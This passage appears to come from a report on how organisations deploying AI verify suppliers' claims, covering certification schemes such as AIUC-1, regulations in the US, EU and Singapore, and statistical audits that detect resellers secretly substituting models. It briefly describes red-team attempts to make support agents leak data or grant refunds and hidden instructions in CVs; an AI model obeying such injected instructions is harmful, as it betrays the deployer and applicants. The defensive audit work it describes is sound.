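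MDS-09 adds cryptographic signatures, which link the file to whoever holds a secret signing key. Without a signature, an attacker who replaced both the weights and the published checksum could go unnoticed. The control calls for verification whenever the model is transferred or loaded from storage. The audit steps are slightly narrower and cover verification before deployment or distribution. The auditor also checks who can use the signing key. Signatures and checksums are strong evidence that nobody has changed a file, but they are no evidence that the model was good to begin with, because the provider's signature would also cover any harmful tendency that training left in the weights.

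MDS-10 requires continuous monitoring for sudden changes in performance. The auditor checks that the provider has chosen suitable measures, set baselines and thresholds, connected them to alerts and investigated problems. But a provider can only notice changes in what it measures. If it tracks only accuracy and speed, it might not notice that the model has become more likely to follow hidden instructions.

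The auditor's work on the other eight controls follows a similar pattern.

| Control | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|
| MDS-01, training pipeline | Procedures, code, data handling and infrastructure, with staff interviews |
| MDS-02, scanning of model files | Scanning tools, their settings and reports, and whether the provider fixed what they found |
| MDS-03, model documentation | A sample of model cards, checked for completeness, accuracy and consistency |
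| MDS-04, documentation requirements | The provider's standards for what each model's documentation must contain |
| MDS-07, hardening against attack | Protective techniques, the provider's test results and any loss of performance |
| MDS-11, model failure | Backup arrangements and the provider's tests of them |
| MDS-12, open models | Risk assessments for published weights and guidance for people who use them |
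| MDS-13, file formats | How the provider saves, converts and loads models safely |

The last entry seems to contain an editing mistake. The document is for audits of model providers, but the text under MDS-13 describes the responsibilities of companies that run orchestration services, which connect models to other software.

None of the steps for the 13 controls requires the auditor to test the model. The auditor inspects procedures, code, settings and the provider's own test results. A control in another domain, on security boundaries for agents, comes closer to requiring a test, because the auditor has to "evaluate the model's internal safety mechanisms", such as its refusals. An auditor could do this by trying some prompts or just by reading about those mechanisms. The guidelines leave room for professional judgement, so a customer could ask whether the auditor did more than the written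 steps.

Inspecting records can still catch a provider that never ran the tests it advertises. But an auditor who relies on the provider's tests also inherits their flaws. In Żatuchin's lottery experiment, for example, an auditor who saw only the records for one wording of the request could have found them complete and accurate without learning how the model answered the other wording.

### STAR for AI

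The Cloud Security Alliance also runs a public registry where companies can show that they have completed an assessment. Its *STAR for AI* sets out the registry's levels. For Level 1, a company submits a completed AI questionnaire. If its answers pass an automated scoring system, it earns an enhanced version of Level 1 called Valid-AI-ted. For Level 2, it needs both a pass in the automated scoring and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside body.

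For Level 2, people audit the company's management system, and software scores its questionnaire answers about everything else in the matrix. A company could therefore reach Level 2 without any auditor working through the 13 model security controls. The automated scoring probably improves the answers, because it penalises vague or incomplete ones, but the software can't verify whether a detailed answer is true.

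A reviewer should look up the exact service in the registry and check the model provider separately from the application provider. If the company that sells the job-application assistant has reached Level 2, the reviewer learns little from that about the company that trained the model. Some entries also rest on other schemes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, an AI product for coaching sales staff, for example, includes AIUC-1 as a partner entry.

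These documents also rely on one another. An auditor following the alliance's guidelines collects the provider's SOC 2 and ISO reports as evidence of independent assessment, and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate counts towards Level 2. A supplier with five badges may therefore have gone through only two or three separate examinations.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC set out to provide standards, audits and insurance together. The standard's six domains are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

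Two organisations examine each agent. An accredited outside auditor assesses the supplier's controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes this arrangement, and Schellman (2026), the first accredited auditor, gives the same account. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, adds that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs.

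Schellman's Sigman (2026) writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that the whole assessment typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the supplier's policies and safeguards and helps the supplier fill them. It then tests the agent, and the auditor carries out the full audit.

Testers try to make the agent fail. Kvist told VentureBeat that they make thousands of attempts to get a customer-support agent to grant undeserved refunds, make racist remarks or reveal another customer's data. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) puts the test library at more than 5,000 scenarios, but many are variations on the same attack, and their relevance depends on the agent's tools. Mindgard sells AI testing, so it has a reason to suggest that customers need more testing. Even so, a library written mainly for support agents might contain few malicious CVs. Thousands of attempts can also miss a rare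 failure.

The July 2026 release of AIUC's standard requires outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside its intended scope, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. The supplier also needs adversarial testing at least quarterly. The audit is annual and, according to Mindgard, the certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so two certificates issued a year apart may be based on rather different requirements.

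The frequent retests are an advantage over an annual audit, but a customer needs to see the results. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a retest. A deployer could use the contract to require the supplier to report a failure within a few days.

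The certificate covers a particular agent rather than the whole company or the underlying model. This is sensible, because the same model can be fairly harmless in one product and dangerous in another that lets it send email. AIUC argues that testing the underlying model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". By the same argument, the certificate's tests are evidence only about the configuration that was tested. If the certified assistant could only read applications, and the human resources office then connects it to a mailbox, the tests don't establish whether the new configuration is appropriately controlled.

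The standard requires little evidence about the underlying model. The main evidence about its misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction is the model developer's own test results. Suppliers must assess their model provider's data handling, security and compliance, but this requirement does not mention the model's behavior. Checksums and signatures for models are among the measures a supplier "may" take, rather than those it "should" take. Flagging risky outputs for human review and giving users a way to intervene are both optional requirements. A reviewer relying on human review as a compensating control should therefore check that the supplier included it.

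The supplier is responsible for a change of model at first. It has to name someone who approves such changes, test the new version internally and keep a record. AIUC's regular tests might not cover the new version for up to three months. In its advice to financial regulators, AIUC lists a new model version among the changes that should lead a bank to reassess its deployment.

### The dispute over AIUC's independence

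Zeltser's first objection is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. AIUC has a method for scoping audits, and in its July 2026 filing it proposed a definition of an agent for the Financial Stability Board to adopt. But a shared definition would not stop a supplier from submitting its safest product, so buyers would still need to find out, as Zeltser advises, which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

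He also objects that the supplier picks its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. An AIUC-1 auditor has the same reason to be lenient when reviewing a client's paperwork. The risk is smaller for the technical tests because AIUC runs them regardless of which firm the supplier chooses.

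Zeltser's most serious objection is to AIUC's combination of roles. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. According to Sigman, AIUC also helps suppliers prepare for tests that it will run itself, which is another reason for concern.

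AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certifies. Kvist told VentureBeat that insurers have "an incentive to tell the truth", because an insurer loses customers to cheaper rivals if it overstates risks and has to pay the claims if it understates them. VentureBeat adds the example of car insurers, whose crash-testing standards encouraged airbags and seatbelts years before the government required them.

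The reply is only partly convincing. In the same interview, Kvist said the balance sheets of big insurers would back the policies. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer, that it earns commission from a partner that would pay the claims, and that part of this commission may depend on how low losses are. If so, AIUC would lose commission and perhaps its partner's trust after a run of bad certificates, but the partner would bear most of the immediate loss. Suppliers also buy the insurance separately from the certificate. If a certified supplier doesn't buy it, a failure by its agent could damage AIUC's reputation but wouldn't cause an insured loss.

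None of this is evidence that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. The company discloses its commercial interest and says certificates should "never substitute for" a deployer's own judgement. Its certificates would be more credible if a separate organisation ran the tests or if suppliers published the full results.

In October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). Zeltser had pointed out that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's own authority, whereas the AICPA governs SOC 2 and accredited bodies certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The partnership partly addresses that criticism, but it would address the larger one only if it also separated the testing from the insurance.

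### What each document leaves unknown

A reviewer should first confirm that the scope of each document includes the product under review, and can then use the table below to decide what to ask for next.

| Document | Who produced it | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers, including STAR for AI Level 1 | The supplier | What the supplier claims in writing | Whether the claims are true |
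| Valid-AI-ted questionnaire | The supplier, with automated scoring | That the answers met the scoring system's standard | Whether the claims are true |
| SOC 2 Type I | An accounting firm | That controls were suitably designed and in place on one date | How the model behaves |
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm | How well the controls worked over a period, with exceptions | How the model behaves |
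| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | That the organisation has a working system for managing security risks | How the model behaves, and which risks the organisation accepted |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | That the organisation has a working system for managing AI risks | What the organisation's tests found, and whether the model is safe enough for this use |
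| STAR for AI Level 2 | A certification body and the supplier, with automated scoring | The same as ISO/IEC 42001, plus a scored questionnaire | Whether the answers about model security are true |
| Audit of the matrix's model security controls | An auditor | That the provider documents, tests, signs and monitors its models | Whether the provider's tests missed something |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC and an accredited auditor | That a particular agent passed AIUC's tests and has the required controls | How the agent behaves outside those tests, with other tools or after a change of model |

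## What do regulators and governments expect a deployer to confirm?

Regulators mostly require deployers to understand the system, manage its risks and answer for the results. This is looser than requiring them to find out how the model will behave in a particular job, which certificates leave open. The rules differ a good deal in how much evidence about the model they require, and some of the most relevant ones are unfinished or do not apply yet.

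### Banks in the United States

For 15 years, American banks had unusually detailed guidance on checking models built by others. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. They wrote it long before generative AI, with quantitative models in mind, such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default.

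Banks had to validate the models they bought. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models* quotes the instruction to treat purchased products by "following the same principles as applied to in-house models". According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks had to obtain evidence of how the supplier developed the model, validate the model independently and plan for disruption at the supplier. They also had to review each model at least once a year.

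Suppose a bank buys a model that scores loan applicants, and the supplier explains the design and hands over its test results. The bank's validators can change one input at a time to see whether the score moves sensibly, run a second model on the same applicants and look into the disagreements, and compare predicted defaults with actual ones a year or two later. None of these checks requires the supplier's code. RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates models for clients, lists code it can't review, developers it can't interview and missing data sets among the usual obstacles.

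On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). It still covers other AI models, so it applies to a bank's fraud-detection model that produces a score but not to a language model that drafts the letter to the customer.

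The agencies also relaxed the guidance for the models it does cover. Sullivan & Cromwell note that sound practice for a purchased model now means "developing an understanding of the model", monitoring it and analysing its outcomes. The guidance sets no fixed schedule for validation and does not explicitly call for a contingency plan. The agencies accept that suppliers' trade secrets may limit what a bank can see. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

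The OCC writes that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism, which is probably the safer reading. Sullivan & Cromwell quote a footnote in which the agencies keep the power to act on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

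Banks' general risk management must still cover generative AI, and the agencies recommend that banks use their broader governance practices to decide which controls such tools need. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now sort out many AI concerns themselves, especially about agents. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues in effect that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that existing expectations still apply. Both seem right. A bank that buys the job-application assistant must manage its risks, but this guidance does not specify what validating the model would involve.

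The 2011 methods would only partly fill the gap. Validators could change the name on a CV and see whether the summary changes. Comparing the assistant's work with later outcomes would be much harder, because a bank never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

More guidance may follow. In April the three agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies had not yet issued it when Sullivan & Cromwell wrote about it on 29 April. A request for information only collects comments, so it would not change what a bank has to establish.

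### Singapore's financial institutions

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or operates it. Institutions can adapt their approach to their own risks.

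The guidelines take effect in two stages, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Sections 3 and 4, which cover oversight and risk management systems, take effect on 7 October 2027. Sections 5 and 6, which cover controls over an AI system's life cycle and the institution's own capability, follow on 7 October 2028. The November 2025 draft had proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS proposes comprehensive AI risk management guidelines*.

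That change matters to a security reviewer because the draft put third-party AI, testing and change management under life-cycle controls. If the final version keeps that arrangement, an institution will have to list its AI uses and rate their risks by October 2027, but will have another year to meet the expectations about the models themselves.

Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the draft's rating for each use, which is based on the harm a failure could do, the complexity of the technology and how heavily the institution relies on it. The rating determines how much testing the use needs and how much the institution should know about the supplier's work. An institution also has to assess how open its AI suppliers are about how they handle key risks. A bank remains responsible even if its supplier gives a weak answer.

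On suppliers, the draft asked for more than a policy document. Institutions would examine suppliers' practices and find out what a model was built from, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. They would also consider what could happen if many institutions relied on similar models. In *Singapore Authorities Consider Stepping Up AI Risk Oversight In The Financial Industry*, Verdantix interprets the draft as requiring institutions to request evidence that suppliers have suitable AI controls and to review those controls. Most of this evidence is still about the supplier's organisation, and a supplier could provide much of it with a management-system certificate.

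The testing provisions dealt more directly with the model. Fintech News Singapore lists tests for performance, stability, fairness and robustness, with separate results for different groups of people and independent validation for high-risk uses. After deployment, institutions would monitor a system for changes in behaviour and be able to switch it off. They would also have to decide how to treat changes made through fine-tuning, retraining and updates. For a hosted model, they can do this only if the supplier tells them about the change.

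The draft called for documentation that could let an independent reviewer replicate a system's results. This requirement would be hard to meet with a hosted language model, because the model may not give the same text again even if the institution saves its prompts and outputs. A sensible reviewer would probably accept a similar error rate when repeating the test.

In March 2026, MAS also published an AI Risk Management Toolkit, developed by a consortium of financial institutions and other industry partners. It includes case studies and a handbook with 17 broad recommendations, each supported by suggested practices. The toolkit is not binding, but Hogan Lovells expects MAS to examine AI governance more often in routine inspections. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

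### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the information a deployer receives about a model depends on the deployer's place in the supply chain. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their own systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their legal duties. It must cover at least the intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size, input and output formats, licence, and the type and origin of the training data. Providers may protect their trade secrets.

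This minimum list does not include test results. The provider has to record its evaluation results in separate technical documentation, which regulators can request. A company building a recruitment tool could therefore receive every item on the list without learning how often the model follows instructions hidden in a CV. The company could argue that it needs that figure to understand the model's limitations, but the Act does not specify a test that the provider must run.

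The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. It includes a standard documentation form that marks which entries go to the EU's AI Office, to national authorities and to companies building on the model. Signatories agree to answer those companies' requests for information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The form also has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a checksum for downloadable weights or, for a hosted service, just the web address that receives requests.

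Article 53 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of many open-source models do not have to supply this documentation, although users of those models can at least examine the weights.

A deployer that buys a finished product is not entitled to Article 53 documentation. If the product is high-risk, the deployer instead receives instructions for use from the application provider. The job-application assistant would probably be high-risk, because the Act lists systems that analyse and filter job applications. Its instructions would have to state the accuracy the provider had tested and any known circumstances that could reduce it. This is evidence of how the whole product behaves, not just the model. But for recruitment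 systems the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body, so the deployer still relies on the provider's account.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which are mostly about use. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and employers must tell affected workers before using such a system at work. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and stop using the system. Article 26 does not require the deployer to repeat the provider's tests before starting.

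A deployer can unintentionally take on a provider's duties, which are far heavier. Suppose the human resources office sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants instead of using the recruitment product. If the supplier did not intend the assistant for that high-risk purpose, the office may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It would then be responsible for the risk management, technical documentation and testing that a supplier would otherwise have handled. Reviewers should therefore check whether the requested use matches the one the supplier intended.

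The Act originally set most high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. A reviewer should check the date in the current text before assuming that a supplier already owes its customers these instructions.

### Federal agencies in the United States

Two sets of US government guidance are relevant to these reviews. Most of the guidance on securing AI systems is still being prepared, but the guidance on buying and using them already applies.

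NIST handles the security work. Federal agencies use its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and overlays adapt that catalogue to particular kinds of systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a concept paper published in August 2025, lists five planned overlays, including one for adapting and using generative assistants and two for agents. The only overlay outline NIST lists so far, from January 2026, is for predictive AI, so reviewers of generative assistants have no draft overlay to work from.

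NIST renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", but the overlays still cover the same systems. NIST has not changed its older documents, so reviewers may need to search for both terms.

Even a finished overlay would cover only some of what a reviewer needs to check. NIST is focusing on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and on components such as training data, weights and configuration settings. An overlay could help an agency confirm that nobody had tampered with the weights, but it would help less in checking whether the model writes misleading summaries.

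The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025, applies the institute's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It organises desired outcomes and suggests which to prioritise. An organisation could use it to find gaps in its own programme, but meeting those outcomes would not amount to a test of a particular model.

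The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issues the purchasing and use rules. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 contains one of the clearest testing duties in any of these regimes. Before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI, it must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world results. AI is high-impact if it serves as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, as a tool for screening job applicants probably would.

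Agencies often cannot see inside a purchased model, so OMB requires an agency without access to the code, model or data to test it another way, such as by querying the service and observing its answers, or by giving the supplier test data and obtaining the results. The first method is considerably stronger, because a supplier that runs the test itself could tune the system to the data or report only its best attempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement in writing for a particular use.

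A later memorandum, M-26-04, deals specifically with buying large language models. It implements a July 2025 executive order requiring the government to buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Both requirements concern the model's behaviour and are difficult to test, yet the minimum evidence agencies must request is an acceptable use policy, a model or system card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including evaluation results, but under the order they should avoid demanding weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. The contract gives the requirement some force, because if an agency drops a supplier for non-compliance, the supplier may have to pay for removing its model.

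### Where a supplier's description is enough

The table compares what each regime asks of the organisation using the model. The testing details in the Singapore entry come from the November 2025 draft.

| Deployer | What it has to establish itself | What it can take from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| US bank using generative AI | That its general risk management covers the tool; SR 26-2 prescribes no model test | Not specified in SR 26-2 |
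| Financial institution in Singapore | The risk of each use, with testing in proportion to it | Information about the model's lineage and the supplier's controls |
| EU deployer of a high-risk system | That it uses, oversees and monitors the system properly | Tested accuracy and known limits |
| EU company building on a general-purpose model | That its own system meets the Act, if it is high-risk | The model's capabilities, limits and technical details |
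| US federal agency with high-impact AI | How the system performs in tests before deployment | Test results on the agency's data, if it has no better access |
| US federal agency buying a language model | That the contract and documents meet OMB's requirements | The model card and other evidence of neutrality and truthfulness |

When an AI system could seriously affect people, regulators tend to require evidence about its behaviour. They tend to accept a description when the buyer is further from decisions that affect people or the model is general-purpose. This division of work is reasonable, since thousands of deployers repeating the same tests would waste a lot of effort. But it depends on someone earlier in the chain having run a test relevant to the deployer's use, and the model provider may not know about the job-application assistant.

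None of these regimes sets a pass mark for prompt injection. A federal agency could meet a reasonable reading of M-25-21 by testing a screening tool on ordinary CVs and finding it accurate, without including one malicious CV. Some governments can examine models directly, but a deployer can't assume they have tested its configuration.

The rules also rely on the documentation describing the model that is actually running. An EU provider must keep its documentation up to date, and an institution in Singapore may have to understand where its model came from. Neither duty gives the customer of a hosted service a way to check which version answered a particular request.

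## Can a reviewer confirm which model is answering?

Model identity means that the model answering a request is the same model and version the reviewer approved. A reviewer can check this fairly easily if the deployer holds the weights. If another company runs the model, the reviewer has to infer its identity from the answers, unless that company agrees to provide stronger evidence.

### Weights on the deployer's own machines

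Suppose the human resources office runs an open model on its organisation's own servers. The checksums and signatures that MDS-08 and MDS-09 require of model providers let its staff confirm that nobody has changed the weights. They compute each file's checksum and compare it with the published one. If the checksums use SHA-256, a common formula, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum.

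To check the signature, staff need the public key that matches the provider's secret key. They should get it from somewhere other than the download site, since an attacker who broke into the site could replace the key along with the files.

A hash match on the day of the download does not show that the server is loading the same file six months later, so the deployer should repeat the check whenever the server loads the model. Many deployers also convert the weights to a less precise format to save memory. The converted file has a different hash, which the provider never published, so the deployer has to record its own. The standing instructions, the temperature and the software that runs the model also affect the answers, and a hash of the weights covers none of them.

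The hash ties test results to a particular file. If the office tested the assistant in March and the hash is the same in September, the reviewer knows that the March results came from the same weights. Neither the hash nor the signature is evidence of how the model behaves, since both would be just as valid for a model that obeys every hidden instruction in a CV.

### Testing a remote service

A customer of a hosted service sees only its answers, and comparing them word for word with those from a known copy of the model doesn't confirm which model is answering. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two open models, with the models set to always pick the most likely token. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly. Differences in chips and software probably explain this, much as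 server load explained the varied answers about Richard Feynman.

The comparison therefore has to be statistical. For a prompt $x$, the claimed model gives each possible answer $y$ with some probability, $P_{\text{claimed}}(y \mid x)$. The service gives it with probability $P_{\text{served}}(y \mid x)$. Cai and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the provider is honest and the two are equal for every prompt the customer might send:

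$$H_0: P_{\text{served}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{claimed}}(y \mid x)$$

The auditor, who runs the test, collects answers and decides whether they are too unlikely under the hypothesis that the claimed model is answering. Rejecting this hypothesis when the provider is honest is a false accusation, and accepting it when another model is answering is a missed substitution. Requiring stronger evidence to reject the hypothesis reduces false accusations but increases missed substitutions, so the auditor usually fixes the false-accusation rate, often at 5%, and then tries to catch as many substitutions as possible.

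A dishonest service can make this harder by diverting only some requests. If it sends a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them to another model, the customer sees a mixture:

$$P_{\text{served}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{claimed}} + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{other}}$$

If a reseller diverts 10% of requests to a cheaper model and a reviewer sends 200, about 20 of the answers will come from the cheaper model. Suppose the reviewer has a test for answers that look odd for the claimed model, and it flags 2% of that model's own answers and 30% of the cheaper model's. A service that used only the claimed model would return about four odd answers. The reseller would return about ten, roughly six from the cheaper model and four from the claimed one. A single odd answer is therefore weak evidence of substitution, and most of the substituted answers don't look odd.

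A reviewer who raises the alarm at eight or more odd answers will wrongly flag an honest service just under 5% of the time and catch the reseller about 75% of the time. Raising the threshold to nine cuts false alarms to about 2%, but the reviewer then catches the reseller only about 63% of the time. With the same measure, the reviewer can improve both figures only by sending more requests. If the job-application assistant relies on this reseller, about one applicant in ten gets a summary from a model that the deployer has not tested.

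### What researchers found at resellers

Some intermediaries appear to substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) reported on what it calls shadow APIs, services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send the requests. People use them because the official services are expensive or unavailable in their countries. The researchers found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in 187 academic papers, and audited three popular ones.

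Researchers tested eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. An endpoint is the address where one service offers one model. They sent each endpoint a set of crafted questions and compared the answers with fingerprints of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Two services' GPT-5 endpoints most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another three endpoints matched the advertised model, but much less closely than the official service did.

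Some of the 11 mismatches may not be fraud. In four of them, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which is unlikely to save the provider money. These four could be fingerprinting errors or careless routing. But when the researchers tested the method on six endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, so fingerprinting errors probably don't explain most of the mismatches.

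A matching fingerprint did not guarantee similar answers either. All three services' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched the model's fingerprint, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, while Google's own service scored nearly 84%. The researchers could not establish why.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, April 2026) reports measurements of 10 commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one interface and send one bill. Its tool, GateScope, asks each model 55 questions five times each and uses features of the 275 answers, such as formatting and the number of reasoning steps, to classify each answer by model. It recognised about 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. Of the nine gateways with GPT-5 results, one also reached 97% and three were below 50%,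 the lowest at 13%. Another gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

These shares do not directly measure diverted traffic, because hidden instructions or unusual settings could also make genuine answers look unfamiliar. A gateway may also have changed its routing since the tests.

Both studies compared intermediaries with the model developers' own services, so they could not have detected a developer substituting a model. Zhang and colleagues also excluded documented routes such as Microsoft's Azure and the marketplace OpenRouter, and they don't claim that their rates apply to the 14 shadow APIs they didn't audit. A deployer that buys directly from a model provider has little reason to expect a failure rate near 46%.

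The findings matter more when a supplier buys access to the model on the deployer's behalf. The supplier of the job-application assistant, for example, could be using a cheap gateway without mentioning it. A reviewer can ask which company bills the supplier for the model and check whether that company is on the list of subcontractors.

### Detecting a diverted share

Simple tests of a model's identity perform badly. Cai and colleagues found that models asked what they are typically name only their family and developer, and often claim another identity if given a hidden instruction to do so. They also tried to distinguish models from quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely and cost less to run. Classifiers trained on the text performed at about chance level. A statistical comparison of the two sets of answers detected some cases where the copy had completely replaced the original,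 but did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the copy.

The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens reveal more about its identity than its text does. But many services don't disclose these probabilities, and a provider that does could stop to avoid scrutiny. Researchers have therefore concentrated on extracting more information from the text.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin's *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (July 2026) describes IRIS, an audit that asks the service for random numbers and strings. Models are bad at producing randomness, as Żatuchin showed with lottery tickets, and each model's answers are skewed in a different way. IRIS learns these patterns from samples of the claimed model and of likely substitutes, then counts how many of the suspect service's answers would be unusual for the claimed model.

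To test the audit, the researchers mixed real answers from 17 models so that in each trial one model secretly replaced another on 30% of requests. In 218 of the 272 pairings, the two models' habits differed enough for the audit to be usable. In those pairings, it caught an average of 85% of the diversions with 80 requests and flagged honest services 1.7% of the time. It also estimated the share of requests diverted, typically to within about four percentage points. The other 54 pairings mostly involved closely related models or claimed models with no distinctive habits.

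The number of requests an auditor needs to detect a substitute model depends on how much its answers overlap with the claimed model's. If the substitute often gives answers that the claimed model almost never gives, the number grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of requests diverted to the substitute, so halving that share doubles the number needed. If the answers overlap heavily, the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the share quadruples it. Detecting a reseller that diverts a few percent of its traffic to a close relative of the advertised model may therefore take too many requests to be practical.

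Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October, address the 10% case with ordinary prompts. Their method needs a copy of the claimed weights. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising it would find each token in the service's answer. The score for a whole answer is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, $H_t$ is the average surprise expected at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. Answers from the claimed model should score around zero. A service that used a higher temperature would raise all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the batch balances around zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. The alarm threshold comes from trial runs of the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, and it ranged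 from five to eight answers in 200.

The audit's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve two open models as claimed. The table shows how often the audit caught a simulated service that claimed to run one of those models, Qwen3.8-27B, but diverted 10% of 200 requests.

| Model that answered the diverted requests | Caught, short answers | Caught, long answers |
|---|---|---|
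| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling of different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The previous release was the hardest to detect. With long answers from the developer's platform, the detection rate never rose above 7%, even when the service diverted a quarter of 400 requests to it. This matters to a security reviewer because a service that is slow to upgrade would still be running the previous release, which may have weaknesses that the developer has since fixed. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

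### Honest changes that look like substitution

A provider can switch step-by-step reasoning on or off, add its own instructions or choose a different temperature without changing the model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that such changes can affect a coding agent's behaviour more than switching to a cheap substitute model does.

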